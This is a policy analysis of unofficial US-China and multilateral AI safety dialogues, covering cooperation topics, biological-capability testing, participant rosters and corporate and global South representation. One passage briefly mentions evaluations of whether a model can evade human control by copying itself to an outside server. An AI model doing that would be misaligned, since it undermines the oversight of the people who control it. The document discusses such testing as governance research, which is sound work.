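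The authors conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, though they don't advise rivals to avoid the other two. None of their ratings is higher than moderate, but the ratings are judgements, and each covers a wide range of work. For example, evaluations include both testing whether a model produces biased text and testing whether it can break into a computer network, which carries much more risk.

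The authors did not rate the benefits, and this omission matters most for protocols. Protocols look safe because they mostly record what everyone already knows, which also limits what either side can learn from them. A shared rule for reporting incidents could still lead companies to report more of them. Governments can also bend standards to suit their own industries, as the authors acknowledge.

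The study is even less useful for finding neglected topics, because it covers only areas where cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters. Its example for verification, for instance, came from an IDAIS meeting in Venice.

The document studies are also not fully independent of one another. Siddiqui led the Oxford comparison, was joint first author of this one and commented on the IAPS brief. He also works for the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind IDAIS. These roles give him a good knowledge of the field, but his involvement in all three studies makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

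Bucknall and colleagues also report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than those from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and stayed ahead, although Americans working without foreign co-authors still produced most of the research. Their chart leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it stops just before the unofficial dialogues multiplied.

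Given these figures, dialogues should not be treated as the only channel. Scientists may already be working on a topic that no Track 2 meeting has discussed. But joint papers can fill a gap in research and still leave one in diplomacy, because co-authors mainly exchange results they can publish, and few of them have the job of briefing a government afterwards.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by a wider group of scientists, cites the study in a passage on areas where competitors lose little by collaborating. The passage lists certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as examples. The list omits Bucknall and his colleagues' view that evaluations are harder than the other two.

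### Testing for biological weapons

These methods can give conflicting results. One example is tests for dangerous biological capability, which developers use to find out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

In January 2025, dangerous-capability testing only half met the standard of shared concern, because American companies ran such tests and Chinese companies mostly did not. Siddiqui and his colleagues nevertheless recommended it as a topic for official talks. The case for calling it a shared concern has since become stronger. According to China Daily, the new Chinese framework warns that extremists could use AI to design and make biological weapons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations increasingly resemble American and British ones.

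On safety, Guest and Williams argue against sharing the technical details. Testers often try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities by wording their requests carefully or giving it extra training. Anyone who learns these methods also learns something about how to obtain those abilities. Guest and Williams are less concerned about tests for evading human control, such as whether a model can copy itself to an outside server, because a rival could hardly use that ability as a weapon against another country. But they warn that the methods for these tests might also help people build more capable AI agents.

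Bucknall and his colleagues have the same worry about biological tests, but their rating is only moderate. To get around the problem, they suggest that rivals could study what makes any test reliable, for instance by checking whether the questions were in a model's training data. Rivals could also build common testing software, or use secure systems that keep the test data private.

All three studies therefore treat the details as too sensitive for an ordinary Track 2 meeting, but they differ on whether official talks solve the problem. Siddiqui and his colleagues leave the subject to governments, but explaining how to draw out a dangerous ability to a Chinese official reveals as much as explaining it to a Chinese professor. Official talks do help prevent unintentional disclosure of what a country's models can do, because the government chooses what to reveal.

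Sheehan calls technical discussions of such tests "delicate but doable". He would favour techniques that add much more to safety than to capability, and would discuss only general approaches to testing if the details proved too risky. He reserves Track 2 for less sensitive matters. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise want government experts to exchange testing protocols for a short list of risks that includes biological weapons.

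Practitioners rate the subject highly too. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from Track 2 or AI safety to score 12 topics for official talks, as he described in ChinaTalk. Weapons risks and biosecurity controls on models were among the highest-scoring topics when he combined value with feasibility. But the former officials thought only two topics, nuclear risk and fixing flaws in open-source software, had a better than even chance of productive dialogue. The exact ranking means little because there were only 13 respondents, mostly from Kimmel's own contacts. The officials' doubts are still useful because comparing documents could not have revealed them.

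Whether the topic is neglected depends on how narrowly one defines it. Pacific Forum describes the danger that freely downloadable models will speed up the development of biological weapons as "largely neglected" amid the race between the two countries. That complaint is about attention in general and isn't based on a check of what the dialogues discuss.

Some dialogues discuss AI and biology. Besides its forum on the subject, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has run a Track 2 series on biosecurity with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) since 2024. According to NTI, it held one round online, and a later round in Beijing in November 2025 brought together experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations. The resulting *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* calls for joint efforts to assess biological risks from AI and for technical guardrails against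 misuse. A list of dialogues focused on AI could easily omit this series because its subject is biosecurity.

So the dialogues have covered AI and biology at least in part. They may not have covered the technical details of the tests, but Guest and Williams would want organisers to hold back from discussing those. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thinks the obstacles to cooperation on misuse are "less technical than political", since experts already discuss many of these issues at IDAIS and in Track 2 meetings.

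One reason to avoid discussing biological weapons has weakened since 2024. Guest and Williams worried that participants who stressed the subject might seem to reveal that their country's models had improved in that area. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block sensitive questions about biology. An American who raises the subject in a private meeting reveals very little when a company has already announced such a safeguard publicly.

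The danger of teaching someone how to draw out the ability applies to only part of the subject. Experts could discuss what test result should stop a company from releasing a model, and whom the company should tell, without explaining how to obtain that result. Bucknall and colleagues classify agreement on such thresholds as work on protocols, the area where they rated all four risks minimal.

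## Participant lists: who is at the table

Experts at a private meeting could agree on which test result should stop a company from releasing a model. Their agreement would carry more weight if some of them worked for companies that release models. Outsiders can check whether any employees of those companies took part if the organisers publish a participant list.

Four series with China differ enough to make a useful comparison. Three are Track 2: the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security, IDAIS, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations series on the digital economy. The fourth is Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue with the Chinese Communist Party, which covers the whole U.S.-China relationship, including AI.

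| | Brookings–Tsinghua | IDAIS | Digital economy | Asia Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conveners** | Brookings Institution; Tsinghua's CISS | Safe AI Forum, with different partners each time | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations; China-U.S. Green Fund | Asia Society; the Party's International Department |
| **Funders** | Berggruen Institute; Minderoo Foundation | Not named, but no corporate AI labs | Not named | Not named |
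| **Track** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Rounds** | 14, from October 2019 to February 2026 | 5, from October 2023 to 2026 | 8, up to October 2025 | 3, from 2023 to August 2026 |
| **Size** | Over 40 in 2026 | 32 signatories in 2025 | 24 in 2025 | About 40 in 2026 |
| **Professions** | Policy scholars, former officials and officers, at least one AI company | Computer scientists, policy scholars, a few AI companies | Policy scholars, industry associations, investors | Chinese officials and scholars; American business and strategic figures |
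| **Published** | Glossary, essays and short notices, but no roster | Signed statements | Recommendations with a full roster | Short readouts, but no roster |

### Conveners and funders

IDAIS began at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The partners were the Ditchley Foundation, the safety non-profit FAR.AI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked on that meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The forum operated under FAR.AI until the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

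The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The rule does not cover attendance, and company staff signed three of the first four IDAIS statements.

One of the funders of the Brookings–Tsinghua series also takes part in it. Andrew Forrest, who founded the Minderoo Foundation and chairs the mining company Fortescue, gave closing remarks at the February 2025 round, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). He also helped open an event in New York where members described their work, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Attends High-Level Discussion in New York*.

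Guest and colleagues advise organisers to avoid funders with a reputation for being hawkish or dovish towards the other country. They base this on the experience of Pugwash, which lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered biased towards communism. Funders are more open to such criticism if they also speak at the meetings.

### Counting by one rule

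The counts below put each person in one category, based on the first position listed beside their name. If a list gives no position, it comes from another document about one of these series, if one provides it. The rule is crude, but anyone can repeat the count. It ignores second jobs, so a professor who also advises a company counts as a professor.

State-backed laboratories have their own row because they build AI models without being companies. Guest and colleagues describe one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as a leading developer of frontier models. Policy scholars include lawyers, economists and staff of government-linked research institutes who hold no government office.

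The digital economy figures come from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), which lists both delegations at the end. For IDAIS, the table uses CHAI's original list of signatories from Oxford and the Shanghai list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| First post listed | Digital economy, October 2025 | IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 |
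|---|---|---|---|
| Academic scientist | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Policy scholar | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| AI company | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| State-backed AI laboratory | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Other company | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Industry association | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Biosecurity or cybersecurity expert | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Former official or officer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Serving official | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-profit staff | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| No post found | 0 | 0 | 3 |
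| **Total** | **24** | **19** | **32** |

### The digital economy delegations

Sixteen Chinese and eight Americans took part in the October 2025 round. Eleven of the 24 came from companies or industry associations, but none of the eleven worked for a company that develops leading AI models.

The Chinese business participants included an executive of a silicon company, an independent director of a bank and officers of the semiconductor and electronics trade associations. The American side included a senior adviser to a private equity firm, the founder of an investment firm, a partner in a consultancy and a vice president of the insurer Chubb. Naomi Wilson came from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies.

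Several of these Americans work on policy for a living. Chubb's representative runs its international government affairs, Wilson is her association's senior vice president of policy for Asia and global trade, and the consultant, Paul Triolo, leads his firm's work on AI policy. They probably know what AI companies want from governments, but they couldn't describe from their own work how a developer tests a model.

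All the technical participants were Chinese. One is dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits, and another is Qu Qiang, the professor from Shenzhen. Two more are counted as cybersecurity experts, although one of them also directs a research department on data law and may know more about that subject. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on China's AI development strategy, is classified here as a policy scholar but could reasonably count as a scientist. No similar reclassification would add a scientist to the American delegation. The shortage that Concordia AI reported in 2024 can therefore be much worse in one delegation than in the other, and a combined figure for both countries would hide that difference.

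The rule misses former officials. The organisers say former officials took part, but no participant's entry mentions a former office. Dennis Blair, who led the Americans, is a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, but he is listed as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina. The table's count of zero is therefore too low by at least one. Counting former officials requires biographies as well as rosters.

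The participants evidently noticed that AI companies and telecommunications operators were missing, and recommended bringing them in to avoid "government-only dialogues" cut off from the industry. They also suggested a separate series on commercial uses of AI, how models work together, and companies' safety practices. AI developers would have an obvious reason to join that series, but it might leave little time for weapons or loss of control.

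AI developers were still missing from this series almost 18 months after Concordia AI's report, and so were American scientists. One roster can't show whether this had improved since 2024. Finding out would require applying the same rule to the delegations from earlier rounds.

### IDAIS from Oxford to London

IDAIS always included many scientists. In 2023, 12 of the 19 signatories (63%) were scientists, including computer scientists from Toronto, MIT and Princeton.

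By 2025 the scientists' share had fallen to 10 of 32 participants, or 31%. Most of the drop came from others joining, because the number of scientists hardly changed while the list grew by 13. The number of policy scholars rose from four to seven, and the number of non-profit staff from one to six.

The number of signatories from AI companies rose from none in Oxford to three of 24 in Beijing in March 2024: the chief executives of Zhipu AI and RealAI, and ByteDance's head of research. Two of the 31 signatories in Venice that September came from AI companies, as did three of the 32 in Shanghai. The increase therefore came before Concordia AI published its finding in May 2024, and the number had not grown further by July 2025.

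The choice of rule matters when the numbers are this small. Sam Bowman signed in Shanghai as a member of Anthropic's technical staff, but he is also an associate professor at New York University. If the university had been listed first, the count would have included no American AI company. RealAI is also a borderline case, since it is better known for AI security than for building large models. Dan Hendrycks, by contrast, counts as non-profit staff because he runs the Center for AI Safety, though he also advises xAI.

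Two of the Shanghai policy scholars work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which China Focus describes as having direct government ties. Someone who counted them as officials would conclude that the state's presence had grown. Neither list includes anyone whose first listed post is in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

The hosts also affect the mix of participants. Eight of the 32 Shanghai signatories came from the three organisations behind the meeting: the Safe AI Forum, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A meeting with other hosts would probably have had a different balance of professions, even with the same organisers' policy.

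A list of signatories can also leave out participants. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but did not sign. After their discussions, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and technology executives, but IDAIS does not name any of them. The scientists had done the same in Beijing.

The lists also have smaller problems. IDAIS's 2023 list now shows Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in AI governance, at Johns Hopkins University, although she was at the University of Toronto when she signed. FAR.AI marks Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song as signatories in Venice, but IDAIS's Venice list omits both. These differences don't change the number of companies, but they could easily distort a study of how careers or attendance changed.

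The latest round took place in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founding scientists but no company representative. Participants focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, so specialists in those fields would have been more useful than at earlier rounds. The article doesn't establish whether any attended, or whether more companies took part than in Shanghai.

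### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

This series publishes no roster, and its notices have named fewer people over time. Tsinghua CISS named ten of the nearly 40 participants in the February 2025 round in Munich. Its notice of the November 2025 round in Dubai, *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), names two of the more than 30 participants. *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026), its notice of the next Munich round, names none of the more than 40.

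Six of the ten people named in February 2025 belonged to Brookings or Tsinghua. The others were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; Tucker Hamilton, formerly the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations; Forrest, the funder; and Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's director of geopolitics and security policy. Sellitto chaired the session on how to rank AI risks by severity, so at least one AI developer had more than a token role.

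These ten are a poor sample of the whole group. CISS named people who gave speeches, chaired sessions or made closing remarks, and such people tend to be senior. The other 30 or so could include many engineers or none.

Published essays can also help identify members. Sisson wrote alongside other members of both delegations in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In June 2026, five members of Tsinghua's project team published essays in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, covering safety, cooperation, the two countries' routes to general AI, military applications and disinformation. But most people who write policy essays are policy scholars, so a roster rebuilt from their names would appear short of scientists even if the actual membership was not.

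Even when participants are named, their stated posts need checking. CISS describes Colin Kahl, who has led the American delegation, as a former deputy secretary of defense, but he introduced himself at an event published by Brookings (2025) as a former under secretary for policy, a lower rank.

Participants at the February 2026 round discussed alignment strategies, meaning ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Such a discussion is more useful with computer scientists present, so the topic is weak evidence that some attended. The published record doesn't show whether scientists or companies have become more common in this series since 2024.

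### The Asia Society dialogue

About 40 people attended the third round in Beijing on 25 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). The Chinese side came from government departments, local governments, think tanks and universities. Xinhua describes the Americans as figures from the "strategic and business community" and names only one of them, John Thornton, co-chair of Asia Society's trustees.

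In *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, Feng (2026) first says that government officials from both countries took part, but later, in a more detailed description, mentions officials only on the Chinese side. If the detailed description is right, the Chinese side included serving officials while the American participants were all private citizens, a difference that the label "Track 1.5" doesn't show.

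The Americans had more access than private citizens usually get. Wang Huning, China's top political adviser, met them the day before the dialogue, and Liu Haixing, who heads the Party's International Department, gave the main speech. Nothing published shows that an AI developer was in the American group, where it could have raised its concerns with very senior people.

Business people clearly attended, but they may have come from banking or farming, since the agenda also included trade, healthcare and food security. Without names, nobody outside the series can tell whether scientists or AI companies took part in this round or the one in June 2024, so neither round can be scored for those groups.

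### The same people in several series

Adding up participants across the series would count some people more than once. Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and spoke about China's AI sector at the Brookings–Tsinghua dinner in February 2025. Two other leaders of the institute, Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng, belonged to the digital economy delegation. Xiao is also deputy director of CISS and co-chaired a Brookings–Tsinghua session.

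Leaders of one Tsinghua institute took part in three of the four dialogue series. They can carry ideas from one meeting to another and tell organisers when two groups are repeating each other's work. But Americans who hear the same view in three dialogues might think it is more widely held in China than it is.

The two series also share a backer. The Berggruen Institute has funded the Brookings–Tsinghua series and co-hosted IDAIS in Venice, where the institute's president signed the statement. Both series could suffer if Berggruen lost interest in the subject.

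### Which AI developers take part

The published names include five AI companies. Four of them are Chinese.

| Company | Participant's post | Kind of post | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member of technical staff | Technical | IDAIS, Venice 2024 and Shanghai 2025 |
| Anthropic | Director of geopolitics and security policy | Policy | Brookings–Tsinghua, February 2025 |
| ByteDance | Head of research | Technical | IDAIS, Beijing 2024 |
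| RealAI | Chief executive | Executive | IDAIS, Beijing 2024 and Shanghai 2025 |
| StepFun | Co-founder | Executive | IDAIS, Shanghai 2025 |
| Zhipu AI | Founder and chief executive | Executive | IDAIS, Beijing 2024 |
| Zhipu AI | Chief scientist | Technical | IDAIS, Venice 2024 |

The Chinese companies sent more senior people. Their founders, chief executives and heads of research can change what a company does, or at least argue for a change with some authority. Anthropic sent a researcher and a policy director, who would have to persuade their colleagues. However, Anthropic is the only company in the table that appeared in two series.

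OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Alibaba don't appear in any of these lists. OpenAI staff met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. In April 2025 the company's head of safety systems and a research scientist joined a conference in Singapore that researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also attended, according to SCAI (2025). OpenAI's absence from these lists therefore doesn't reflect a general refusal to meet Chinese researchers. The Singapore conference's roster has 111 entries, so one company's staff would attract less attention there than in a bilateral meeting of 40.

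Chinese developers may also be easier to recruit than before. In a September 2026 essay published by CISS, Xiao Qian wrote that China's frontier developers were increasingly willing to discuss governance in public. She cited Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, the Zhipu scientist who signed in Venice. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either man has joined a dialogue since.

Governments have moved faster than unofficial dialogues to include AI companies. In June 2026, G7 leaders invited executives of frontier AI companies to join them at their summit in Évian, France, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). It is odd if unofficial meetings, which can invite anyone, include fewer AI companies than an official summit.

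### What the 2023 handbook advises

Guest and colleagues wrote their advice for meetings about catastrophic risks from AI that escapes human control. Participants would come from American and Chinese institutions but not as official representatives, and most would have technical training. IDAIS closely fits this description. Heide, who co-wrote the advice with two others, was also the press contact for the first IDAIS statement. The advice and the statement both came out on 31 October 2023.

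IDAIS is a good example of the handbook's advice in practice. But the same person helped produce both IDAIS and the handbook, so their resemblance is not independent evidence that the advice works.

The handbook sets no fixed number of participants who should return each time. In Shanghai, 21 of the 32 signatories had signed at least one earlier IDAIS statement, which seems a sensible balance for a group that wants both trust and new contacts. Anthropic and RealAI each sent the same person to two rounds, while Zhipu sent different people.

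Guest and colleagues also recommend inviting people with varied opinions of the other country, so that neither delegation consists only of hawks or doves. Job titles don't reveal such opinions, so a count like the one above would not show that a roster balanced by profession contained only people who already favour cooperation.

Chinese participants are probably closer to the state on average than American participants. This doesn't seem to be a reason to exclude anyone, but it probably should affect how others interpret what Chinese participants say, since some of them may not be free to disagree with their government. Pugwash worked under a similar imbalance between Soviet and American scientists.

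The handbook's advice on secrecy applies directly to company staff. A confidential guest list stops one controversial guest from damaging everyone else's reputation, but participants lose some public credit for their work on safety. CISS's February 2025 notice named about a quarter of the participants, which resembles the handbook's compromise of naming only some guests. However, if organisers kept names private to attract companies, industry attendance could rise without any published list showing it.

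### The argument over companies

In the podcast from Geneva that Brookings published in July 2026, David Edelman made the basic case for including companies. He argued that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, was invented mainly by the private sector with a good deal of help from academics, so no government has a monopoly on it. He was objecting to proposals for purely intergovernmental bodies, but the point applies to unofficial meetings too. Pugwash could leave out companies because governments controlled the bombs, but a meeting about AI that leaves out developers is missing the people who decide when to train and release a model.

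Developers also know things that the other participants probably don't, such as which safety measures failed in practice and how much a proposed test would cost. And they can act without waiting for a law. If two companies each decided to report a certain kind of accident, they could start the following week.

However, participants' power to act on what they discuss depends on who attends. A researcher can explain why a safety test is unreliable but usually can't promise that their company will replace it. Guest and colleagues warn that participants may feel misled if they overestimate someone's influence and that person's employer then does the opposite of what was discussed. They advise organisers to make sure everyone understands these limits, which is particularly important when one delegation includes chief executives and the other includes junior staff.

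A developer may support rules that are easy for it to follow but expensive for smaller rivals, and present this as concern for safety. Competitors who promise one another to delay a release may also break competition law, even if their motive is good. Participants in a dialogue can reduce the legal risk by discussing what evidence should lead a company to delay, and leaving each company to decide alone.

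Export controls create a further risk for individuals. American rules can treat a conversation as an export if it passes controlled technology to a foreigner, although they generally exempt published information. A company's lawyers may reasonably prefer to send someone from the policy team, who is less likely to know controlled technical details.

Leaks can harm a country as well as a company. IAPS warns about accidental disclosures about a country's systems, and company engineers are the most likely to make them. Guest and colleagues add that employers who fear leaks may stop their staff from attending. They suggest writing guidelines against sharing technical details, choosing participants who can be trusted to follow them, and discussing concepts instead of methods.

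Sending policy staff instead of researchers removes much of the risk of leaks, but the meeting loses some of the expertise the company was invited for. A company could send one of each, with an agreed list of subjects that the researcher will not discuss. This would take one more seat per company, which a meeting of 40 has room for.

Organisers can also let companies comment on a proposal without writing it. In Beijing and Shanghai, the IDAIS scientists settled their statement first and then presented it to Chinese executives. This order limits commercial influence on the text, although the separation was only partial because some company staff had also signed. IDAIS describes no comparable session with American executives at any of its first four rounds. Adding one would be simple and would reach companies that have never signed a statement.

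Sandia National Laboratories suggests America's national laboratories as a source of technical knowledge without commercial interest, and proposes that its own Cooperative Monitoring Center help organise future dialogues. This is a good suggestion for biological and nuclear risks, which the laboratories know more about than most AI companies do. But a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia for the US government's nuclear security agency, so Chinese participants might well regard Sandia's staff as officials. The staff also have no say over when a private company releases a model.

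## Countries and groups outside the US–China exchange

Three of the four series compared above are bilateral by design, so one would not expect their rosters to include Indian or Kenyan participants. Concordia AI's database is similarly limited to China–Western dialogues. Neither the rosters nor the database can show whether the rest of the world is missing from unofficial dialogue as a whole.

In its 2025 report, ITU describes technical experts from the global North and the global South sharing their approaches in Track 2 dialogues. The global South is a loose term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. The passage names only two Track 2 statements, both from IDAIS, and its claim is much easier to defend if China counts as part of the South.

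### Who was in Singapore

On 26 April 2025, Singapore's government brought scientists, company staff and officials together to agree on priorities for safety research. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). China Focus reported that it had 88 co-signatories from 11 countries.

The number of countries is right, but the document lists more than 88 people, and it lists them as contributors in their individual capacities, not as signatories. The figure of 88 may come from a shorter list of authors. Contributors commented on a draft, which commits them to less than signing it would.

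The document doesn't name the 11 countries, so they can only be inferred from the contributors' institutions. Fifteen contributors worked for Chinese institutions and about 20 for Singaporean ones. Most of the others worked in North America or Western Europe, with a few in Japan, South Korea and Australia. No Indian, African, Gulf or Russian institution appears, and Chile appears only through a branch of Inria, a French research institute. Some contributors may have grown up in countries that seem to be missing, since people don't always work in their home country.

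China Focus also says the existing research network includes institutions from Singapore, India, Brazil and South Africa. Of those four countries, only Singapore had an institution on the 2025 list.

People from 13 countries attended the second meeting, in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists an official from India's IT ministry, a researcher from the Indian group Digital Futures Lab and an employee of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Someone from each of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the non-profit AI Safety Asia also attended. No listed affiliation is clearly African, Latin American or Russian, but a few small organisations are hard to place.

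The newcomers could comment on the priorities but had little control over drafting them. All 14 members of the 2026 steering committee came from institutions in the United States, China, Canada and Singapore, and six had signed the first IDAIS statement.

### What a third-country host changed

Holding the meeting in Singapore seems to have helped most in bringing in companies. Of the four big developers missing from the dialogue rosters, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had staff among the contributors in both years, Alibaba had one contributor in 2026, and DeepSeek had none.

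The Singapore meeting also benefited from its timing. Two months earlier, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the Singapore meeting, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had left the false impression that people disagree about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise. His argument holds only for technical research, because the meeting excluded policy, which the governments had quarrelled about in Paris.

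It is hard to tell how much attendance at the Singapore Conference on AI was due to Singapore's role as host and how much to the timing. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), Singapore's minister for digital development said that about 8,500 people were in the city for a major machine-learning conference, which she believed was meeting in Asia for the first time. Many of the company researchers had probably come for the machine-learning conference anyway.

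A host can also speak up for countries like itself. A year later, in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Teo asked the AI community to broaden participation, because few countries shape frontier AI but many societies will feel its effects. She worried that small countries would come to depend on systems they could neither control nor fully inspect, a concern that an American or Chinese host would have had less reason to raise.

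### Dialogues in other regions

Unofficial meetings on AI do take place elsewhere, but most have other purposes.

The closest Indian counterpart to the US–China dialogues was a closed-door meeting in New Delhi, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) organised with two Indian think tanks before India's AI summit. The government's principal scientific adviser and senior officials from the IT and foreign ministries attended. They met Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped found IDAIS, and Anthropic's Michael Sellitto, who had also joined the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The meeting had the form of a Track 1.5 dialogue, though the organisers don't call it that. Participants discussed safety, jobs and caste-based bias, which they said others often overlook. It was a single event, and a series would do more to build trust.

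Southeast Asia has a regular forum, the Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI). ASEAN is the region's association of states. Representatives of nine countries attended the network's August 2025 meeting in Thailand on AI in defence, according to the *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025). Several speakers were serving generals or colonels, so the meeting was less unofficial than the label "Track II" suggests. Speakers proposed a regional code for military AI, joint exercises and a centre for sharing intelligence on threats. Their concerns included arms races and deepfakes, but the summaries of their talks barely cover the training of frontier models.

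Other meetings in the region have dealt with civilian policy. Brookings' *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way* draws on six roundtables that AI Safety Asia held with officials, companies, academics and civil society. A business council brought ASEAN officials and American companies together in Kuala Lumpur, according to Indiplomacy's *USABC Workshop on ASEAN's AI Safety Ecosystem* (2025). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* (2025) reports that ASEAN governments endorsed an official AI safety network in October 2025. The network is an obvious body for outside experts to brief.

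African meetings have focused more on development. In July 2026, diplomats from 31 African embassies in Tokyo met AI experts to discuss governance, skills and digital infrastructure, according to UNDP (2026).

Dialogue with Russia seems to be at an earlier stage. NTI (2026) lists a possible workshop for experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, but it would cover safeguards against the mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons rather than AI itself. For Latin America and the Gulf, the clearest evidence is that people attended meetings convened by others, as the G42 employee did in Singapore. Either region may have its own private series of meetings.

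### Harms that people already face

Including more countries and groups might also change what people discuss. On 17 February 2026, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, human-rights groups and academics, co-hosted a meeting on AI governance with an Indian research centre. Tewari and Hickok (2026), in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, report that many participants, particularly from the global South, thought of safety primarily in terms of present harms, such as biased outputs, discrimination, misinformation and the loss of trust in institutions. Some warned that too much emphasis on frontier risks could lead people to overlook these harms.

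Participants wanted several things on the agenda:

- joint work on harms that communities face now, without waiting for everyone to agree on what "safety" means
- independent testing that could last for decades, and purchasing rules that reward safer products
- shared reporting of AI incidents
- data, tests and training material suited to local languages
- a real say for people who work with victims of online abuse

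Groups elsewhere raise further concerns. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) describes an African roundtable that month at which Ambassador Philip Tigo objected to systems that take African data, keep the value abroad and leave the continent dependent. Brookings' *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* places AI-assisted scams among the top concerns for Southeast Asia.

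Tewari and Hickok don't name the speakers or say how many held each view, so their account shows that the objection exists but not how common it is. It also doesn't show that anyone dropped a present harm from a dialogue to make room for a frontier risk.

The 2026 Singapore document is a fair test of the objection because scientists concerned about extreme risks helped lead it. It has separate priorities for sexual-abuse images and for chatbots that harm vulnerable users. It says the science on the images is fairly mature, and the main difficulty is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove. Regulators can act on that, but scientists at a private meeting can't do much about it. The document excludes policy, so it does not address who should own data or profit from it. The objection is therefore stronger when it concerns economic power than when it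 concerns present harms in general.

The two agendas also overlap more than either side tends to admit. The Singapore document calls for safety tests in many languages. If a model's safeguards are weaker in Swahili than in English, Swahili speakers get a less safe product, and anyone seeking help with a weapon has a reason to ask in Swahili. An expert on African languages would be useful at a meeting about frontier AI safety for that reason alone.

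Inviting more people from the South would bring in differing positions. Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that many Southern countries put access to computing power and training data ahead of regulation, but the GNI participants mostly wanted stronger safeguards. An organiser who invites only officials may therefore hear much less about harm than one who also invites civil society.

### The case for a small table

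Organisers reply that a few countries can agree on more than many can. David Edelman of the Brookings–Tsinghua series told Brookings in July 2026 that international organisations might struggle even more than governments to keep up with AI. He expects talks between the United States and China to keep leading the global discussion because those two countries have the most to gain and lose. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that agreements on developing frontier models mean little without the United States, where most of those models are built.

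The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to Brookings' summary of a UN scientific panel's findings. An agreement between the two countries could in principle cover about 90% of that computing power.

By contrast, Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that AI risks do not stop at the borders of a closed group. It is criticising a coalition of democracies that would exclude China, but the argument applies equally to a dialogue between only the US and China. The argument is true, but countries and groups exposed to a risk may not be able to prevent it. The table below shows only who would have to act.

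| Problem | Who has to act | Would the United States and China be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| One side mistakes an AI accident for an attack by the other | The two governments and their armed forces | Yes |
| Developers lose control of a frontier model in training | Companies and governments where such training happens | Mostly, for now |
| Someone steals a model from a laboratory or data centre | Every country that holds a copy | No |
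| Someone misuses an openly released model | Its developer before release, every country afterwards | Only before release, and only for their own models |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | AI developers, and every country that sells synthetic DNA | No |
| An AI incident in one country could recur in others | Every country where people use the system | No |

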